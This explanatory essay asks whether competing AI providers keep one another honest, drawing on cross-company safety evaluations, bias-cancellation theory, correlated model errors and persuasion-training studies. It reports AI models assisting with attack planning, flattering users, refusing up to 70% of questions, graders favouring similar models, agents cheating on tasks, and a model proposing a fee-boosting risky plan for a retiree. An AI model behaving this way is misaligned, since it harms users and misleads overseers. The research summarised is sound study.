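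There is little evidence so far on whether competing AI providers would check one another. OpenAI and Anthropic found faults in each other's models in 2025, but a plan to repeat the tests fell through. Comparing providers' answers works badly when the providers share a bias or their models make the same mistakes. Honest advice probably wins a provider business where users soon find out that an answer was wrong, but it may lose business where they don't.

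### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results on 27 August. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six models were already on sale. Each company relaxed some safety filters around its models so that the other could run the tests.

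*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's most laborious test. One copy of Claude played users with strange or harmful requests in thousands of simulated conversations. Another copy scored the replies, usually without being told which model had written them. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with requests such as planning a terrorist attack on a sporting event, and in most cases a simple direct request was enough. OpenAI's o3 often matched or outperformed Anthropic's best models. Every model except o3 had some trouble with flattery, and Claude Opus 4 was one of the two that most often encouraged users who seemed delusional.

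OpenAI (2025) found different weaknesses in Claude. In tests of whether models make up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. Refusing avoided many false statements but made the models less useful, and their accuracy was still low on the questions they answered. The Claude models also resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) less well than o3 and o4-mini.

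Both companies published real criticism of a competitor, which is more than the large accounting firms did when they inspected one another before 2002. But the incentives were similar. Each company had a reason to soften its criticism, because it knew the other was about to publish a report on it, and the two exchanged results beforehand to avoid major misunderstandings.

Both companies also had something to gain. Anthropic looked candid, and its praise for o3 was believable because it came from a competitor. OpenAI could quote that praise and point out that the criticism applied to older models, since it had now released GPT-5, which it said was much better at avoiding flattery, invented facts and misuse. It wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found "generally align with our own active research priorities", which suggests that OpenAI learned little from the tests that it didn't already know.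 VentureBeat presented the exercise as a way to help businesses choose a model. A company that expected to do badly would have had less reason to take part.

The tests compared the two companies' models on unequal terms. Anthropic couldn't use tests that required reading a model's private reasoning, and it knew its own models better than OpenAI's. It admitted that its set-up might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage on tasks that used outside tools, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*.

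Soon after the tests, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. It alleged that OpenAI had broken Anthropic's terms of service by using Claude data for competitive purposes, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*. Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher who worked on the tests, still hoped they would become a regular practice.

Unlike an ordinary auditor, a competitor that studies a model closely enough to find its faults may also learn how to build a better one. The tested company therefore has a legitimate reason to limit access, but it could also use that reason as an excuse to hide faults.

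The two companies tried again in 2026. In September, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that they had come close to an agreement. According to a Chinese summary, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the contract would have been legally binding, and each company would have promised not to keep the other's data. Ehsan's *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (2026) reports that the deal failed at the contract stage.

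Even a signed deal would have covered only models already on sale. A competitor would have found a dangerous fault after the public had begun using the model, whereas the four assessors OpenAI has since hired can examine models before they are finished. Tests of released models also miss much of what happens inside a company. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro reported that the state's attorney general called the break-in at Hugging Face one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If he is right, a competitor testing from outside would probably have missed most of them.

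### When opposite biases cancel

A user can ask several AI systems the same question rather than wait for companies to test each other. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) worked out when this would protect her even if every provider's goals differed from hers.

Suppose a patient is choosing between an old treatment, worth 10 to her, and a new one, worth 9. She doesn't know these values, but the AI systems have the information to work them out. Each provider cares about her welfare but has a bias for or against the new treatment, perhaps because its owner sells one of the two. The table shows what each choice is worth to providers with different biases.

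| Her choice | Worth to the patient | Provider with bias −1 | Provider with bias +2 | Provider with bias +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old treatment | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| New treatment | 9 | 8 | 11 | 12 |

A weight of 2/3 on the provider with a bias of −1 and 1/3 on the provider with a bias of +2 cancels the biases, because 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 2 = 0. The weighted mix then gives the new treatment a value of 2/3 × 8 + 1/3 × 11 = 9, the same as the patient's. No weights can cancel biases of +2 and +3, because every weighted average of 2 and 3 is at least 2. Every mix of those two providers therefore gives the new treatment a value of 11 or more and ranks it above the old one.

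The patient doesn't have to calculate the weights. She is protected because one provider gains by telling her the truth. If she is about to choose the new treatment out of ignorance, the provider with a bias of −1 has a reason to tell her the facts, because her switch to the old treatment would raise its result from 8 to 10. The providers with biases of +2 and +3 would both lose if she switched, so neither has a reason to inform her.

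The general proof uses the same idea. In a stable situation, no provider can gain by changing how its AI system answers. Each provider therefore likes the present outcome at least as much as the one that would follow if it told the user everything. The present outcome is then also at least as good when judged by any weighted mix of the providers' aims. One such mix matches the user's aims, so she can't be worse off than she would be with full information.

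The match can be approximate. Suppose everyone's values are on a scale from 0 to 1, and some weighted mix of the providers' aims, plus or minus a constant, is always within ε of the user's. In any stable situation, she then gets at least what a single provider with exactly her aims would give her, minus 2ε. If ε is 0.05, she loses at most 0.1. The error counts twice because the mix's value may be up to ε too high for the present outcome and up to ε too low for the honest one.

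The theorem has other assumptions, and some are demanding:

- All the AI systems have the same information.
- Each provider commits in advance to a way of answering, and the user knows what it is.
- The user draws the best possible conclusions from everything the systems tell her.
- One provider with exactly her aims could have led her to her best choice.

Knowing how a system answers is a lot to ask of a user when companies replace their models every few months.

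Collina and colleagues relax some of these assumptions. In one version, the user reports her honest beliefs and usually picks the option that looks best. She still does nearly as well if the overlap between her information and the systems' meets some further conditions. In another version, she tries every system, measures how well each serves her and then uses only the best one. She no longer needs an adviser who could lead her to her ideal choice, but she must measure the systems accurately.

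Even in that last version, the providers care only about what she does, and gain nothing from being the one she picks. Real companies want to be picked, for the fee. That incentive should help a user who can judge advice well, since providers would compete to serve her, but it could hurt one who mistakes pleasing advice for good advice.

The researchers also tested how easily a mix of imperfect AI systems can match a person's values. They created 100 slightly different judges by rewording one set of instructions, and asked each to score 1,000 ethical dilemmas. The best weighted mix had about 52% less squared error than the best single judge. In a similar test on real people's film ratings, the reduction was more than 70%. A plain average did worse than the best single judge on films, so a user can't get the same benefit just by averaging the answers.

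The 100 ethical judges all ran on one OpenAI model and differed only in their instructions, so they are weak evidence about companies with commercial interests. A test with nine different models is closer to the case of competing providers. In that test, a mix of the models matched people's answers to opinion surveys more closely than any single model did, across a wide range of questions.

### Biases on the same side

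Collina and colleagues don't discuss auditors or rating agencies, but their condition suggests why competition among them often failed to help the public. Agencies paid by borrowers resemble the providers with biases of +2 and +3. Some are more lenient than others, but all have clients who want high grades. Adding a third agency with a bias of +1 would bring the best available mix closer to honesty but still leave it biased upward. An agency with a bias of −1 could offset that bias. Egan-Jones may have played this role when investors paid it and it rated the same companies as S&P. Having investors pay isn't always enough, though, because some of them, such as life insurers, also wanted high grades.

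AI providers probably have opposing biases on some questions and the same bias on others. Each provider wants a different answer when a business asks whose system it should buy, but they all earn more from a yes when it asks whether it needs AI for a task at all.

Models also differ in their values, which should help them check one another. Anthropic described a study that used more than 300,000 invented scenarios to force models to choose between competing principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI gave very different responses to many of the scenarios, and so did models from the same company.

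An older result requires much less of the user. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts considered advisers who can leave facts out but can't get away with false statements. A wary listener who knows what an adviser wants can assume the worst about anything missing, which pushes even a single adviser to reveal everything. A naive listener can't do that, but she will still reach the right decision if, whenever she is heading for a wrong one, at least one adviser prefers the right one and can prove the case for it.

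The patient in the example could therefore be quite naive, as long as the provider with a bias of −1 could show her convincing evidence for the old treatment. The providers with biases of +2 and +3 would both withhold that evidence. Claims are easiest to prove when the user can check them herself. An AI system can cite a clinical trial for her to look up, but it can't prove that a business will still be making money in five years.

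### The same wrong answer twice

Even unbiased AI providers can catch each other's mistakes only if they make different ones. Their mistakes may well overlap, because companies train their models on much of the same text from the internet and use similar methods.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one widely used set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would match a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models made highly similar mistakes even when they came from different companies.

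*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved. When a model graded others, it tended to favour those that made mistakes like its own. In 2025, Anthropic used Claude to score both companies' models, which could have helped Anthropic's models, although o3 still did well.

Some of the overlap in the models' errors may be harmless. If the answer key to a test question is wrong, every good model will appear to make the same mistake. Some questions also have one tempting wrong answer that people choose as well.

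A rough calculation shows how much overlapping mistakes can matter. Suppose two models each get 10% of four-option questions wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and they give the same wrong answer on about 0.3%, so an answer they agree on has a 0.4% chance of being wrong. Now suppose that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong half the time, and that when both are wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time. Both are then right on 85% of questions and they give the same wrong answer on 3%, so the chance that an agreed answer is wrong rises to 3.4%.

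The second opinion is still worth having because it cuts the risk from 10% to 3.4%. But the user may think the remaining risk is about an eighth of what it is. Enron's investors were in a similar position, since many of the opinions they relied on were based on the same audit.

Disagreement is more informative. If two systems give different answers, at least one is wrong, and the user knows to look further.

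### What a simulated audience rewards

If users can't reliably spot bad advice by comparing systems, the most persuasive provider may win their business. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens to AI models trained to win over an audience, using two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Each model wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for real political candidates and social media posts about news stories. It wrote two versions of each, and an audience of 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, said which they preferred and why. The researchers then trained the model to write more like the version most of the audience had chosen. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o checked the trained models' messages on new products, candidates and stories for falsehoods and other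 harmful content. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

Training helped modestly, with the trained models beating the originals 52% to 58% of the time in most tests. The table shows how often the models' messages contained problems before training and after training with the second method.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
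| Misdescribed products in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, comes from Qwen's social media posts. About 17 of 1,024 posts contained disinformation before training and about 49 afterwards. Llama's rate on the same task fell by more than a quarter. The summary also pairs some gains with harms from a different model. For example, it lists Llama's 4.9% gain in votes beside Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation.

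The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou gave the simulated people only an age, an income and similar details instead of a short biography, populist rhetoric and misdescriptions of products still increased. But disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

A simulated audience might like things that real people don't, so the researchers also tested Llama's sales pitches on human readers. The readers preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), close to the result in the simulation. This is good evidence that the pitches had become more persuasive, but not that people would keep buying from a seller who had misled them.

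The audience in this experiment, simulated or human, had only the messages to judge by. Nobody could buy a watch case, find that it wasn't made of silicone, and tell a friend to avoid the seller. The probability of exposure in the earlier inequality was therefore close to zero, and there was no reputation to lose. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might know enough to punish invented claims. The experiment gives reason to worry about markets where customers rarely discover false claims, but it is a poor guide to other markets.

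### Who pays, and for what answer

AI providers earn money from users who subscribe, from employers who buy access for their staff or build a model into their own products, and, more recently, from advertisers. OpenAI started testing advertisements in ChatGPT early in 2026, though it said they would not influence the answers.

Users who pay for their own AI advice don't always prefer the answer that is best for them. They want a spreadsheet fix to work, but when they ask whether a business plan is brilliant, they may be hoping for a yes. This limits the advantage they seem to have over investors who rely on ratings the borrower bought, which is that the person paying is also the person relying on the answer.

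In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the standard model in ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered people excessively and praised bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened other signals that kept flattery in check. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a trial with a small group of users had gone well, and OpenAI released the update.

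One can read the episode either way. Ordinary users' earlier ratings had helped produce the flattering version, and users liked it enough for it to pass its trial. But when users complained publicly, the company reversed course much faster than any rating agency reversed its mortgage ratings. The flattery was so crude that people could post screenshots to mock it. A milder version would have been harder to notice, and that summer's tests still found some flattery in nearly every model from both companies.

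When an employer pays for an AI, someone else may rely on its answers. In one of Anthropic's simulations, a financial professional asked GPT-4.1 to plan the investments of a 68-year-old retired widow who had said she was worried about market swings. The plan put 55% of her money into shares, including funds that use borrowed money to magnify gains and losses, and cryptocurrency. According to Bowman and colleagues, the plan would have raised the firm's annual fees from about 0.97% of her savings to between 2.6% and 3.2%. On savings of $1 million, that is at least $16,000 more a year.

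Competition between AI providers wouldn't protect this widow, because she has no say in which model her adviser uses. If one company's model refused to write the plan, he could try another's, as a mortgage bank could try another rating agency. But a scrupulous adviser would prefer a model that warned him about the risk, and a firm that feared lawsuits might too.

Advertising also makes the payer someone other than the user. A hotel that advertises would like an AI system to recommend it, whether or not it suits the traveller. A provider that biased its recommendations this way could lose users once they noticed, but one slightly biased recommendation among many is hard to notice.

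### Publishing the best score

Users who can't judge AI systems themselves can consult public rankings, and providers compete hard for a high place in them. On Chatbot Arena, one of the best known, people see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one. The site turns millions of these votes into a score for each model.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, reported that a few large companies could privately test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. This is close to the ratings shopping that banks did before 2008, except that the company is choosing among its own products.

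The effect can be large even if nobody cheats. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of s. The highest score will be too high by about 2s on average, compared with 0.56s for a bank that picks the better of two ratings. In practice some versions are better than others, so part of the top version's advantage would be real. Collecting new votes after the release would also correct some of the error.

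The site's operators disputed parts of the study and argued that giving more tests to a company that submitted more models wasn't unfair. That may be a good answer to competing companies, but it doesn't help a reader who sees one score and doesn't know how many others there were.

The ranking also measures what people like, which raises the problem of flattery again. Meta advertised a score near the top of the ranking for Llama 4 Maverick, but the version that earned it was an experimental one tuned for conversation. The version Meta released to the public ranked far lower when the site tested it. Outsiders found the discrepancy within days because they could download the released model and compare the two.

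### Where AI is easier to check

That speed is the main reason to doubt that AI providers will repeat the history of the rating agencies. Anyone with a modest budget can put a thousand questions to a model and publish the results, whereas nobody could ask Moody's to grade the same mortgage bond a thousand times.

Some outsiders already check AI providers. In December 2026 the security firm Gray Swan reported in its tracker that leading models' rates of cheating ranged from 0.8% to 62.8% when they acted as agents. Models that anyone can download did worst, according to *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026). A business can use those figures to avoid buying the worst models. Gray Swan has a tie to the industry, since Zico Kolter, one of its founders, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, but another firm can run similar tests and see whether it gets similar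 results.

AI providers are also easier to switch. A person who distrusts one chatbot can open another in a minute, while a listed company may need months to change its auditor and a borrower can't easily do without a rating from Moody's or S&P. Switching is harder for an employer that has signed a long contract or built a model into its software, or for a user whose chatbot has years of notes about her.

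These advantages are worth most when mistakes show quickly. The table gives a rough judgment of how competition might affect different kinds of request.

| Request | When the user could notice a mistake | What competition probably rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a computer program | Minutes, if she has good tests for it | Correct answers |
| Find a court ruling on a point of law | Minutes, if she reads the ruling | Correct answers, at least from careful users |
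| Judge her business plan | A year or more | Encouragement, unless she wants criticism |
| Invest her pension | Decades, and luck may hide it | Confidence and a pleasant manner |
| Say whether a friend has wronged her | Perhaps never | Taking her side |

Even the first row has exceptions, because a program that fails quickly can also have a hidden flaw that a thief finds two years later. A user who never reads the court ruling is in no better position than an investor who trusted an AAA rating.

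Waiting for the outcome won't work for the lower rows, but testers can sometimes measure bias without knowing the right answer. They can have a model mark the same business plan 100 times as the user's own work and 100 times as a stranger's. If the plan averages 8 out of 10 as the user's and 5 as a stranger's, the model is flattering users, however good the plan is. The same method could show whether a model recommends riskier investments when the adviser earns a higher fee. It can't reveal a bias that stays the same in both versions, such as a tendency to recommend more use of AI.

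Testers could run an experiment like that on every major model in an afternoon. Any effect would depend on what the paying customers want. An employer choosing a model to review its own investment plans would probably want the one with the smallest gap. The financial adviser with the widowed client might not. Some people who ask about their own business plans would also rather get the 8.
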